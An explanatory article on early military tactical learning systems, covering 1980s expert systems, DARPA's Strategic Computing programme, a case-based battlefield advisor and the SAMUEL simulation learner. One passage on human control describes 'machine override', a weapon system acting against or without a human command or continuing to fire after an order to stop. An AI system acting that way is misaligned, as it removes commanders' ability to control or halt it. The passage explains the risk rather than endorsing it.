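# Machine learning for military tactics: how early systems learned from battle data, and how people keep control of them

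## What is a learning system for tactics?

A learning system for tactics is a computer program that gets better at choosing or recommending military tactics as it takes in data about earlier engagements. Tactics are the ways a force conducts a particular fight, such as where it moves, when it fires or jams a radar, and whether it attacks or waits. In one early demonstration program, a staff officer planning an attack typed a description of the situation into an on-screen form laid out like one the officer already knew. The program searched its stored battles for the most similar ones and displayed what the commanders had done in them. The officer could follow a precedent, alter it or ignore it.

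A program of this kind is a tactical learner. It may learn from data on real or simulated engagements, and it may advise a person or make a choice that a machine carries out.

### Hand-written rules and learned ones

In the early 1980s, the usual way to make a computer give expert advice was to write an expert system. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report to the Pentagon from the Defense Science Board, its panel of outside advisers, defined expert systems as problem-solving programs that can match a human expert in a specific domain. The expert's rules and facts are stored in a "knowledge base", separate from the program logic that applies them. For example, a rule might recommend a night attack if the enemy holds the bridge and has no armour behind it. An engineer obtains such rules by questioning an expert and rewriting the answers in a form the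 software can use. The program applies a rule when its conditions hold, and the user can afterwards ask for the chain of rules behind a recommendation. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a large new computing programme from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described this ability to explain as a great advantage over conventional software, whose workings users could not inspect.

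When an expert system's advice fails, a person has to notice the failure, work out which rule was at fault and edit it. A tactical learner uses the record of what happened to change what it recommends next, by storing the case, adjusting a number or revising a rule. The distinction is blurred in places, because some learners produce if-then rules that look just like an expert's, and people still decide which facts the learner receives and what counts as a good result.

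Early systems learned from records of real battles, simulated fights or their operators' past choices. A battle record lists each side's forces, their posture and actions, the terrain and the outcome. In an appendix to the Defense Science Board's report, Robert Everett and James Croke described how such records might accumulate in electronic warfare, the contest of jamming and counter-jamming. Pods on aircraft would record how enemy radars and radios responded to jamming. When a pod could analyse the response on the spot, it would change its jamming at once. The rest of the data, and reports from aircraft sent up only to watch the electronic battle, would go into the plan for the next mission.

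A simulated fight replaces the enemy and the terrain with a model. The program tries a tactic, the simulation computes the result, and the program receives a payoff, a number measuring how well the engagement went. The program can easily repeat this thousands of times, but it learns only about the simulated world.

A program can also learn from an operator's choices, which doesn't require battle results. It observes what the person chooses in each situation and learns to make or suggest the same choice, so it learns the person's bad habits along with the good ones. DARPA envisioned something similar, a cockpit assistant that would be "trained by that pilot to respond in certain ways". Its example was closer to instruction than to learning, though, because the pilot might tell the assistant in advance how sensitive the controls should become if the wing were damaged in combat.

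### Who decides

How a program gets its tactics does not determine who acts on them. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most early systems that learned tactics were built as advisers. They addressed the ordinary work of a command staff, which *Applications of Adaptive Programming Technology to Command Group Training and Performance Improvement* (1978) divided into recognising and assessing the situation, planning the battle, and carrying out and monitoring the plan.

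The Defense Science Board wrote in the main text of its report that "computers are decision-aids, not weapons". But in an appendix, Charles Herzfeld, Corwin Osborn and James Rosa proposed an unmanned aircraft that would loiter over the battlefield and attack high-value targets independently. The task force never settled its argument about the combat value of such vehicles.

People who write about controlling these machines usually describe a loop of sensing, deciding, and acting, and ask where the human stands in relation to it.

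A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves. The battle-management system that DARPA planned for a carrier battle group was of this kind. It would generate several courses of action (candidate plans that a staff compares), run a fast simulation of each and explain which looked best. It would write and send out the operation plan only after the commander had selected a course of action.

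A human on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and the human can stop it or undo its actions. The pilot would be on the loop if the cockpit assistant reset the controls of a damaged aircraft without asking, while the pilot watched and could switch the setting back.

A human who is out of the loop has no part in individual decisions. William Perry and Duane Adams, writing for the Defense Science Board, argued that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to respond within seconds and would get no second chance. They concluded that its computers, "once enabled", had to be able to run without human intervention. A person would still decide to enable the system, but would have no part in the engagement after that.

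Perry and Adams also thought this system could do most of its work with conventional algorithms and did not appear to need machine intelligence for its mission. DARPA's battle manager, by contrast, was to revise its own rules from experience while leaving the choice of plan to the commander. Learning and autonomy are therefore separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other.

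A person in the loop does not necessarily have much influence. DARPA wrote that the computers of 1983 had such inefficient interfaces that an operator might be unable to receive, interpret and act on information in time, even when the information was in the computer.

Writers in this field use the word "override" for two opposite events. In the first, a person rejects what the machine proposes or cancels what it is about to do, as when a commander rejects the computer's top-ranked plan. This is more clearly called an operator veto. In the second, which may be called machine override, the machine acts against a human command or without waiting for one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this danger as early as 1960. Some cases of machine override are much more serious than others. A missile defence system that fires without waiting for a command may be doing what its commanders authorised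 in advance, but a system that keeps firing after an order to stop is out of their control.

### From checkers to the Strategic Computing Program

The idea that a machine could improve at a contest by tracking its results is older than these military projects. Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer who joined IBM in 1949, wrote a program that played checkers. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program recorded each position it reached and whether that position eventually led to a win or a loss, then used this record to choose later moves. It played thousands of games against itself. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master, although its later record against people was mixed. Checkers suits this method because both players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed and games are easy to repeat. SAMUEL, a later US Navy program for learning tactics,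 used simulated fights to get the repetition it needed.

The Navy was already interested in learning machines in the 1950s. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ilachinski, 2020) cites a 1958 *New York Times* article titled "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". The device was the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, and researchers soon found fundamental limits to what it could do. Expert systems produced results sooner. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes a small boom in them and reports that in summer 1981 the Defense Science Board ranked artificial intelligence second among the technologies most likely to make an order-of-magnitude difference to defence in the 1990s.

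DARPA published its Strategic Computing plan in October 1983 and estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. To show Congress and the armed services what they would get for the money, the plan promised an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy. The Defense Science Board had meanwhile set up a task force under the biologist Joshua Lederberg, and its report of December 1984 named seven promising uses of machine intelligence:

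- warfare simulation
- battle assessment and battle management
- electronic warfare
- autonomous vehicles
- ballistic missile defence
- the Pilot's Associate
- logistics management

The task force approved of DARPA's choice of test problems but warned against assuming that anyone knew exactly how to make a computer understand a changing battle well enough to plan for it.

These plans included learning. DARPA wrote that the Navy's battle manager would modify its expert system "in the light of empirical results" at the end of every phase of an engagement. Elsewhere, the same document treats systems that learn from experience as a future extension.

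The system the contractors built relied mainly on knowledge that people had written down. According to the Good Science Project's history of the programme's military applications, early studies divided the Pilot's Associate into five expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a cockpit simulation. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. When the five systems were combined, each pursued its own objective, and the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which let the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and make its advice consistent. The project's prospects had faded by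 about 1991, and the system never reached an operational cockpit.

Battle management went better. The Navy gave the developers a room near its Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and the same live data that the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and reported its problems. By 1987 the system could finish certain planning tasks in 90 minutes instead of fifteen hours. It too was a set of expert systems. The Good Science Project describes improvements that people made to the software after officers had used it, and mentions no automatic revision of rules after an engagement. So the programme's most successful tactical software improved with experience because its users and programmers learned what to change.

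The wider programme faded at the end of the decade. Salisbury puts its total cost between 1983 and 1993 at more than $1 billion, and judges that it produced useful expert systems for narrow purposes but not the general-purpose one its founders had hoped for.

### The price of a rule

Expert systems needed many rules, and the rules were expensive, as the systems' own supporters acknowledged. The Defense Science Board estimated that a laboratory demonstration needed about 100 rules and could take a day to answer, while a system for life-or-death use would need 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second. Until shortly before the report, each rule had cost some $1,000 to produce, and the task force thought the rules might cost more than all other hardware and software combined. DARPA expected its carrier battle manager to need some 20,000 rules, which would have cost $20 million at that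 price. The agency had budgeted $48 million for all its military applications over the first three fiscal years. The $20 million figure is rough, because better tools might have lowered the cost per rule and interactions within a large body of rules might have raised it.

Besides costing money, writing rules requires an expert for the engineer to question. John Cushman, a retired lieutenant general who wrote the task force's appendix on battle management, doubted that there were any experts in modern warfare on land and in the air, because nobody had yet fought such a war. He proposed to create experts by putting commanders through realistic simulations, watching who succeeded, and then reducing their knowledge to rules. Letting the program itself go through the simulations is a short step from there.

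Rules also go out of date, and an enemy has good reason to make them obsolete. DARPA described a computer-controlled radar used in a then-recent conflict. The other side, which owned the same model, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split into four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but troops in the field had no way to program it into the radar. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test a correction, and have it flown out to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA used this example to argue for expert systems, whose rules people can change faster than ordinary code. That shortens the repair, but a person must still work out what the enemy did and how to counter it. Salisbury notes that expert systems proved hard to update and maintain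 in practice.

The Defense Science Board suspected that expert systems for complex problems would not be worthwhile until engineers could automate knowledge gathering. It recommended programs that would read books and journals, or question experts directly, and build their own rules from what they learned. Such programs would still need someone to have worked out the right tactic and put it into words. A tactical learner offered a way to avoid that step, since it needs only examples of what people did or some measure of how the fighting went. Someone still has to collect and code the battle records, build the simulation, or sit at the console while the program observes. But one simulation can be used for any number of trials, and recorded battles can be searched again for each new plan, whereas an engineer has to extract every hand-written rule from an expert separately.

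## How did a program draw advice from a library of past battles?

The program with the on-screen form was a battlefield advisor. Cognitive Systems, a company in New Haven, Connecticut, built it in the late 1980s with partial funding from DARPA. Christopher Riesbeck, of Cognitive Systems and Yale University's computer science department, explained in *Knowledge Acquisition for Case-Based Reasoning Systems* how it worked and what an expert had to do to set it up.

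The advisor used case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting what people did in them. The stored cases make up a case library. A case usually pairs a problem with its solution, but in this library each case was the record of one battle.

Cognitive Systems started the library from an existing database of battles, so the soundness of the program's advice depended on those records. The database came from the Quantified Judgment Model, a method that the military historian and retired colonel Trevor Dupuy had developed to estimate the outcome of a battle from numerical factors. The company's software could turn database records into cases, so an expert only had to add any missing results or explanations and then organise the library.

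Riesbeck presented the method as an alternative to rule-based expert systems, which he thought were flexible and gave nearly optimal answers, but were slow and prone to error. A case-based program can offer only variations on situations it already holds, and its answers are approximate. But it is quick, and it can justify an answer by showing the cases behind it. Riesbeck conceded that rules work better in very limited subjects. In realistic ones, he argued, the rules become numerous and hard to state, and the chains of rules grow long and tenuous, whereas a large library almost always contains something close to the new problem. He based this comparison on the design of the systems and gave no measurements, and his company was developing case-based software.

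To add a battle to the case library, an expert filled in the same form as an ordinary user, plus fields for the outcome and an analysis of why things had happened as they did. This is easier than writing rules because experienced people readily tell war stories but often struggle to state the general principles they follow. Riesbeck gives no cost per case to compare with the roughly $1,000 cost of a hand-written rule. He does point out that the form often lacks the features that make two battles alike, so someone who understands battles still has to specify how the program should work them out.

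### Finding the closest battles

An ordinary database returns only the records that meet a set of conditions, such as every battle in which the attacker had more than 10,000 troops. To find battles resembling the present one, a user has to know what the database contains, replace each value with a sensible range and decide which extra quantities to calculate. The advisor spared the officer this work by using a description of the current situation as its query. It then retrieved past battles in several stages.

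The officer first filled in a form modelled on a battlefield intelligence estimate. The form asked for concrete facts about the forces and the ground, and the officer could leave parts of it blank. The officer did not need to learn a query language.

Next the program calculated derived fields, which are values worked out from the form that users were not expected to type in. The main one was the ratio of the attacker's strength to the defender's. An attack by 50,000 troops on 25,000 has the same two-to-one ratio as an attack by 12,000 on 6,000, although the raw numbers are very different. The ratio is a better guide to who will win than either side's strength alone. An expert created such a field by linking icons on the screen, for instance the two strength fields and a division sign, which avoided syntax errors.

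The program then needed a way to measure how close two values of a field were to each other. This may be fairly obvious for numbers, but a defender's posture is recorded as a word. A hasty defence is one that troops take up at short notice. In a prepared defence they have had time to dig in and lay out their weapons, and a fortified one adds stronger works. A computer cannot tell from the words alone which of these postures are most alike, so the expert arranged the values of each field in a hierarchy. In Riesbeck's example, "prepared" and "fortified" form a group of strong defences, which joins "hasty" in the wider group of all defences. Two values match better when one has to climb fewer levels to find a group that contains both, so a prepared defence counts as closer to a fortified one than to a hasty one. Each field had its own hierarchy because the same value, especially a number, can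 mean different things in different fields.

Each field also had a level of importance. Strength ratios, for example, ranked above absolute sizes. The expert could set the levels by colouring the fields on the form, then fine-tune them by dragging fields up or down a list.

The program ranked the stored battles by their overall similarity to the new situation. A battle did not have to match in every field, and usually none did. The program then displayed the closest battles, along with the actions the commanders had taken and the outcomes.

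An expert could check the settings by entering a test situation and looking at the five best matches. If a plainly dissimilar battle appeared among them, the expert might have grouped the values of some field badly, or the program might not be calculating an important combination of values. Sometimes the database lacked the information that mattered, and no adjustment could make up for that.

Riesbeck reported that experts found the importance levels hard to determine, and that the levels were a less robust guide to similarity than the hierarchies and the derived fields. He called this "initial experience" and did not say how many experts had tried. An expert who says that a prepared defence resembles a fortified one is comparing two familiar things, but to set importance levels, the expert must judge how much posture matters relative to weather in all battles at once. The answer may well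 differ between a river crossing and a fight in a town.

People supplied the advisor's hierarchies and formulas, but the software could set the initial weights itself from the stored battles. It looked at which cases had similar values in their output fields, which record actions and results. Presumably, if battles that ended alike tended to start with similar odds but in varied weather, the odds would receive a higher weight than the weather. Riesbeck advised leaving these weights alone except in special circumstances.

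### A worked example

The battles and numbers in this example are invented. An officer is planning to attack 6,000 defenders with 12,000 troops. The defenders hold a prepared position in hills, and the weather is dry. The library contains three battles.

| | New situation | Battle A | Battle B | Battle C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders | 12,000 and 6,000 | 50,000 and 25,000 | 24,000 and 6,000 | 8,000 and 5,000 |
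| Strength ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Defender's posture | prepared | hasty | fortified | prepared |
| Terrain | hills | hills | hills | flat |
| Weather | dry | dry | dry | rain |
| Attacker's action | to be decided | frontal attack | frontal attack | attack around the flank |
| Outcome for the attacker | unknown | won | lost | won |

Riesbeck's paper does not give the formula that combined the fields. A simple choice is a weighted average. Each field receives a similarity *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and the score of a stored battle is

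score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

Let the similarity between two strength ratios be the smaller divided by the larger, so that 2.0 and 4.0 score 0.5. Identical postures score 1. "Prepared" and "fortified" score 0.8 because they share a narrow group, and "prepared" and "hasty" score 0.2 because they share only the wide one. Terrain and weather each score 1 if they match and 0 if they differ.

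| Field | Weight | Battle A | Battle B | Battle C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength ratio | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Posture | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Terrain | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weather | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Score | | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Score if posture has weight 4 | | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Battle A ranks first, with a score of (4 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.76. The officer sees a successful frontal attack at the same odds and on the same kind of terrain.

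Now suppose the expert decides that posture matters as much as the strength ratio and raises posture's weight from 3 to 4. Battle B moves to the top, and the officer sees a frontal attack that failed even though the attacker had twice the present odds. The two battles differ only in ratio and posture, and they change places as soon as posture's weight passes 3⅓. An expert would have to be very sure of the weight to say whether it should be above or below that value.

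The grouping of values also has a large effect. If "prepared" and "fortified" were not grouped together, so that any two different postures scored 0.2, Battle B would score only 0.56 at the original weights and come last. Battle A would then stay first even if the weight of posture were raised to 4. But an expert can defend this grouping by describing the two kinds of position, and would find it harder to defend a weight of 3 rather than 4.

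The score measures how closely a past battle resembles the new one, so a score of 0.76 does not mean that the attack has a 76 per cent chance of success. Battle B would have the same score if its attacker had won. An officer would also learn more from all three battles than from the top-ranked one alone. Battle A is a precedent for a frontal attack, Battle B shows the danger of attacking well-protected defenders, and in Battle C a move around the flank worked at worse odds, though on flat ground and in the rain.

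### Trying out a plan

Cognitive Systems also had a program called the Battle Planner, apparently the same advisor or a closely related one. A student commander entered a situation and a proposed plan. The program retrieved the best-matching battles in which commanders had used a similar plan, and divided them into successes and failures. The student could study the failures, repair the plan and run the search again.

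Past cases are useful for this because military doctrine gives general rules. A real attack may involve tired troops, a week of rain, or mountains that let the enemy set a trap. No planner can attend to every detail, and only some affect the result. If a similar plan once failed because the attackers were exhausted, the student knows to check how tired the present troops are. The student can then rest them, bring in fresh ones, or change the plan so that their tiredness matters less.

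The Battle Planner also let the student ask what-if questions by changing one detail of the situation, searching again and seeing how the numbers of wins and losses among the retrieved battles changed. In the invented example, the student might replace the prepared defence with a hasty one, or give the attacker another 6,000 troops. A detail that shifts the numbers sharply may deserve the student's attention. But the numbers change because the search retrieves different battles, not because the program simulates the altered one, and in a small library a few unusual battles could account for the shift.

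### The six steps, and which of them is learning

DARPA supported case-based reasoning well beyond this one program. It held workshops on the subject in 1988, 1989 and 1991, whose papers fill much of AI-CBR's *origins of cbr*, a bibliography of the field. Research that the agency helped to fund in this period set out the whole method as a cycle of six steps:

1. Retrieve cases that resemble the new problem, and select the most promising.
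2. Propose a rough solution, usually by taking over the old one or a part of it.
3. Adapt that solution to the differences between the old problem and the new one.
4. Criticise the result before using it, for example by looking for similar plans that failed or by running a simulation.
5. Evaluate it by trying it in the world, and explain any result that differs from what one expected.
6. Store the new case, with its solution and outcome, where later searches will find it.

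The steps do not always run in order. Criticism may reveal a fault that requires more adaptation or another search. If a case does not produce a useful answer, the reasoner starts again from a different one.

The program learns in the last step, which adds a new experience to the library, so the next search may return a different precedent. The program can then reach an answer faster, because it need not repeat work it has already done, and it can reach a better answer, because it has a warning or a model that was missing. Failures are as valuable as successes, because a library that held only victories could show a commander what had worked but would have no examples of the same plan going wrong.

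A case-based program learns in a more modest sense than is usual in artificial intelligence. It keeps its examples, while most learning programs form a generalisation from theirs, such as a rule or a set of numbers, and can then do without them. A case-based program can also form a general rule when several stored cases point to the same solution, but it doesn't have to.

Storing a case helps little unless the fifth step has been done properly, because the program needs a record of how the battle ended, and preferably why. The battlefield advisor carried out the first half of step one and most of the second half, and left the proposing, adapting and criticising to the officer. Adding the new case to the library was optional. An officer who filled in the form before an attack could not yet enter its outcome, so somebody would have had to complete the record afterwards. If users didn't add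 and complete cases, the advisor would learn nothing from use and would give the same answers next year as it gave today.

### What remained unsolved

Each part of the cycle raised difficulties, and three of them bear directly on battles.

A program with a large library of battles needs labels, or indexes, that lead it quickly to the cases worth considering. Researchers called choosing these labels the indexing problem. The program must label a case when it stores it, before anyone knows what future problem the case will help to solve. Suppose it files a battle under "river crossing", but the battle's real lesson is about attacking before supplies have arrived. A planner in the desert with the same supply problem may never see it. Adding more labels increases the chance of finding the battle, but also makes it turn up in searches where it is of no use. Derived features such as the strength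 ratio are good labels, but some take a lot of computation, and calculating every possible one would be impractical.

Even when the search finds a reasonable set of candidates, the program has to choose the relevant case, and surface resemblance can mislead it. Two battles may share terrain, weather and numbers but differ in the one circumstance that decided them, while battles with almost nothing in common on the form may follow the same pattern. A football expert who knows how to threaten two things at once, for example, might recognise the chance to do the same with a knight in chess, though the games look very different. The advisor's hierarchies captured some of this because they let two unequal values count as similar. However, they worked one field at a time, and a pattern such as a trap or a feint depends on the way many facts fit together. Researchers had not settled which abstract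 descriptions a program should use for such comparisons.

The program must then adapt the old solution by finding the parts that no longer fit and changing them without spoiling the rest. Researchers could write strategies for doing this in a particular subject. For example, a program that plans meals can make a recipe vegetarian by removing the meat, provided that the meat has no necessary function in the dish. Researchers hoped to find general strategies so that they would not have to start afresh with every new subject, but whether they could was still an open question. Adaptation is much more dangerous in a battle plan. Suppose the old commander attacked around the flank with tanks, and the new one has only infantry. The slower troops may arrive after the enemy has turned to meet them, so the timing of the frontal attack has to change, and so does the artillery plan. A program that only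 replaced "tanks" with "infantry" would produce a plan that looked complete but might fail because nobody had recorded that the timing depended on the tanks' speed.

The advisor avoided this last problem by giving the precedent to an officer without adapting it. The officer could be expected to notice, for example, that infantry move on foot. This made the program feasible with the methods of the day, but left the hardest part of the reasoning to the officer, as before. The first two problems remained inside the program, where the officer could not easily see them. An officer could reject a bad precedent on the screen, but had no way to know when the search had missed a good one.

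### Was it tested or used?

Riesbeck called the battlefield advisor a "demo". He reported no trial of its advice, such as a count of how often the retrieved battles pointed to a sound plan, or a comparison of officers who planned with the program and officers who didn't. His only empirical remark about its quality is that the importance levels were hard to set.

No outside evaluation has turned up, nor any record that a unit used the advisor or the Battle Planner in the field. Two papers from the project appeared at DARPA's workshops, Dupuy's "Military History and Case-Based Reasoning" in 1988 and M. Goodman's "CBR in Battle Planning" in 1989. AI-CBR lists both among works on the feasibility of case-based reasoning, next to papers on medicine, law and farming. Dupuy also presented the idea at ISMOR, a symposium on military operational research. Its page *Col (Retd) T N Dupuy* lists the same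 title with the addition "A New Approach to the Application of Artificial Intelligence to Battlefield Decision-Making".

An unpublished trial is still possible, since armed forces do not publish every test they run. But the published record contains no accuracy figure for the program and no way to tell whether officers planned better attacks with its help.

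## How did a program learn tactics from simulated fights?

The battlefield advisor needed records of similar battles, which nobody has for many tactical tasks. In the late 1980s the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington began work on SAMUEL, a program that learned from fights it ran in a simulation. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990) describes the program and reports a test of it on the problem of a plane evading a missile. The name stands for Strategy Acquisition Method Using Empirical Learning, and also honours Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program.

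The three researchers were interested in tasks that require a series of quick decisions against an opponent. Such tasks often have no database of examples and no theory complete enough to calculate the right move. People who write rules for these tasks by hand test the rules in a simulator, see what goes wrong and adjust them. SAMUEL automated this process. Simulation was also safer, because a learner has to try many bad ideas to find the good ones, and a bad idea could destroy a real aircraft. In a 1992 conference paper, *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, Schultz and Grefenstette added that a simulation can often run faster than real time.

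The researchers distinguished the simulation model, where SAMUEL learned, from the target environment, where somebody would use its tactics. SAMUEL was meant to keep learning in the background and supply its best current plan from time to time. The user would always have a plan, and the program could experiment without risk to anyone.

### A plane and a missile

The simulated plane and missile move in two dimensions. The missile starts faster than the plane and steers towards the plane's predicted position, but it loses speed as it manoeuvres and drops out of the sky if it becomes too slow. The plane can turn more tightly than the missile, so it may escape if it makes the missile turn enough.

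The program reads six sensors and controls only the plane's turning rate, which has nine settings from 180 degrees one way to 180 degrees the other. The last column of this table shows the conditions of one sample rule.

| Sensor | What it measures | Possible readings | Condition in the sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn | the plane's current turning rate | −180° to 180°, in steps of 45° | 0° to 45° |
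| Time | seconds since the plane detected the missile | 0 to 19 | 4 to 14 |
| Range | distance to the missile | 0 to 1,500, in steps of 100 | 500 to 1,400 |
| Bearing | direction from the plane to the missile, as on a clock face | 1 to 12 | none |
| Heading | where the missile is pointing; 0° means straight at the plane | 0° to 360°, in steps of 10° | 330° through 0° to 90° |
| Speed | the missile's speed over the ground | 0 to 1,000, in steps of 50 | 50 to 850 |

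The rule recommends a 90-degree left turn when the aircraft is flying straight or turning gently left, it detected the missile 4 to 14 seconds ago, and the missile is at medium or long range, pointing roughly towards the aircraft, and moving at anything but an extreme speed. The rule has no condition on bearing, so it applies whichever side the missile comes from.

The six sensors can produce over 25 million combinations of readings. With nine possible turns for each, a table that listed every case separately would have more than 225 million entries. A useful rule therefore has to cover many situations, as the sample rule does. The researchers also wanted rules that people could read, so that an expert could add to them or learn from them.

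At the end of each engagement, the program receives a payoff of 1,000 points if the plane escapes, or 10*t* points if the missile hits the plane *t* seconds after detection. Failures therefore score between 10 and 200 points, and plans that delay the hit score higher. The program receives no feedback on individual turns. The researchers thought that building a critic to judge every turn reliably would take about as much work as writing the best rules by hand.

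### How the plans improved

A plan is a set of up to 32 rules. At every time step, the program counts how many of each rule's conditions the current readings satisfy and keeps the rules with the highest count. It does this even if no rule matches completely, so the plane always has something to do.

The remaining rules may recommend different turns. Each turn gets a bid equal to the strength of the strongest rule that recommends it, and the program chooses a turn at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids. For example, if the best rule for a hard left turn has a strength of 800 and the best rule for flying straight has a strength of 200, the plane turns hard left four times out of five. Adding ten weaker rules for flying straight would not change these odds, because only the strongest rule for each turn counts.

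A rule's strength depends on what happened after the program used it. This is hard to judge because the payoff comes late, and a turn in the third second may be what saves the plane in the fifteenth. SAMUEL shares the result among all the rules that recommended the turns the plane made. After each engagement, it moves each such rule's estimated payoff a little way towards the payoff it has just received:

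new estimate = (1 − *c*) × old estimate + *c* × payoff

In most of the experiments, *c* was 0.01. At that value, an escape raises a rule's estimate from 600 to 604, and a hit after eight seconds lowers it from 600 to 594.8. Over thousands of engagements, the estimates rise for rules that tend to precede escapes and fall for the others.

SAMUEL also estimates how much a rule's payoff varies, and the rule's strength is its average payoff minus the standard deviation. The aim was to favour dependable rules, but the formula penalises variation heavily. Suppose the plane escapes half the time after using a rule, and the missile hits it at ten seconds the other half. The average payoff is 550 and the standard deviation is 450, so the rule's strength is 100. A rule that always leads to a hit at ten seconds has the same strength, even though the plane never escapes.

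Adjusting strengths only helps the program choose among the rules it has. To get better rules, SAMUEL uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of 100 plans, tests them, and breeds new plans from the ones that do well.

Every plan starts with the same nine rules, one for each turning rate, which apply in every situation. The plane moves at random and sometimes escapes by luck. When the plane escapes, SAMUEL copies a general rule that it used and narrows the copy to situations like the one where it worked. For example, if the plane made a 90-degree turn before escaping, when the missile was 500 units away and four seconds had passed, the new rule recommends that turn when the missile is 300 to 1,000 units away and 2 to 11 seconds have passed.

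Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. Every plan flies 20 engagements from random starting positions, and its average payoff becomes its score.
2. Plans that score well below the population's average have no offspring. The others reproduce according to their scores.
3. Crossover takes the rules of two parent plans and divides them between two offspring. Rules that the plane used one after another in a successful escape are kept together where possible, since a hard left may only be useful if the right follow-up comes with it.
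4. Mutation makes random changes to a few rules. It might widen a condition from ranges of 500 to 1,000 to ranges of 200 to 1,000, or replace one turn with another.

Every ten generations, SAMUEL tests the top fifth of its plans in 100 more engagements each and selects the best one to use. In the experiments, the researchers tested this plan on 100 engagements in the target environment. A run of 200 generations involved 400,000 training engagements, not counting these extra tests.

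Chance affects every step, so the researchers ran each experiment 20 times and averaged the results. In one experiment they switched off crossover, which combines parts of good plans, and left only selection and changes to individual rules. The plans did worse throughout the run, by a statistically significant margin, which is evidence that crossover added to what the other two could achieve.

Another experiment compared three ways of dividing 2,000 engagements per generation among the plans. With 20 plans and 100 engagements each, the population improved quickly, then levelled off as the plans became alike. With 500 plans and four engagements each, it improved slowly at first but eventually caught up with a population of 100 plans with 20 engagements each. The researchers used this middle setting from then on.

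The 1990 paper plots its results as curves, but in 1992 Schultz and Grefenstette reported figures for a newer version of SAMUEL. A plane turning at random evaded the missile about 31 per cent of the time, while one using the plan learned after 50 generations evaded it about 82 per cent of the time. In a simulated dogfight, success rose from about 40 to 83 per cent against an opponent that had the same sensors and controls but followed a fixed set of rules.

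### What happened when the fight changed

The 82 per cent came from engagements in which the missile always started at the same distance and speed. The main experiments of 1990 tested how much a plan could depend on such regularities.

Grefenstette and his colleagues defined two sets of starting conditions. Under fixed conditions, the missile began 1,000 units away at a speed of 700, aimed straight at the plane, and only the side it came from varied. Under varied conditions, the distance and speed could each differ from those values by up to 20 per cent, and the missile's aim could be off by up to 72 degrees. SAMUEL trained under each set, and the researchers tested the resulting plans under both.

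The plans from fixed training did well under fixed conditions and much worse under varied ones. The researchers then tested the best plan from each run 200 times in each of 21 environments, which ranged in small steps from fully fixed to fully varied. The plans from fixed training succeeded less often as the starting conditions varied more, while the plans from varied training did well across the whole range. However, SAMUEL learned more slowly under varied conditions, and the resulting plans were slightly less effective than those from fixed training when the missile started in the fixed way.

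The researchers illustrated the problem with a plan that waits three time steps and then turns hard right. If every missile starts at the same speed, the plane can evade it by turning at a fixed time, without reacting to the missile. If the speed changes, the turn comes too early or too late. SAMUEL had no information showing that the constant speed was a feature of the simulator, where the timed turn was a good tactic.

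Sensor errors had a similar effect. The researchers added random errors to the readings of the missile's range, bearing, heading and speed, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of each sensor's full range. A true heading of 66 degrees might read as 90. Plans learned with perfect sensors did quite poorly with these noisy ones, but plans learned with noisy sensors did not do significantly worse when the sensors became perfect.

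Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that a simulation should match the target environment as closely as possible. Where it can't, having more variety and noise than reality is better than having regularities that reality lacks. A difference between the conditions in which a program learns and those in which it is used is called distribution shift, and it also affects programs that learn from real battle records.

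This advice is useful, but the experiments tested only an easy form of the problem. The "target environment" was the same simulator with different settings, and the researchers knew which quantities would change, so they could vary them in training. They did not test the plans against a missile that kept its speed in a turn, or one that followed a different guidance method. Designers can vary what they know is uncertain, but the simulation will leave out any feature of the enemy's missile that they don't know about.

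Schultz and Grefenstette tried larger changes with a simulated unmanned underwater vehicle that had to cross a minefield. Random behaviour never succeeded, so they gave SAMUEL a few simple hand-written rules to start from. SAMUEL learned in fields of 25 stationary mines, and they then tested its best plan in other fields without further learning.

| Minefield | Success with the hand-written rules | Success with the learned plan |
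|---|---|---|
| 25 stationary mines | 8% | 96% |
| 50 stationary mines | 1% | 46% |
| 25 drifting mines | 1% | 91% |
| 50 drifting mines | 0% | 41% |

The learned plan still beat the hand-written rules in every case, but how much its success rate fell depended heavily on what had changed. Drifting mines, which the vehicle had never met in training, lowered it by only five percentage points, because the plan reacted to whatever the sonar picked up and did not rely on a mapped route. Doubling the number of mines halved the success rate, which the researchers attributed partly to the sonar being too coarse and noisy for a crowded field. A commander could not have predicted from the training success rate which of the two changes would do more harm.

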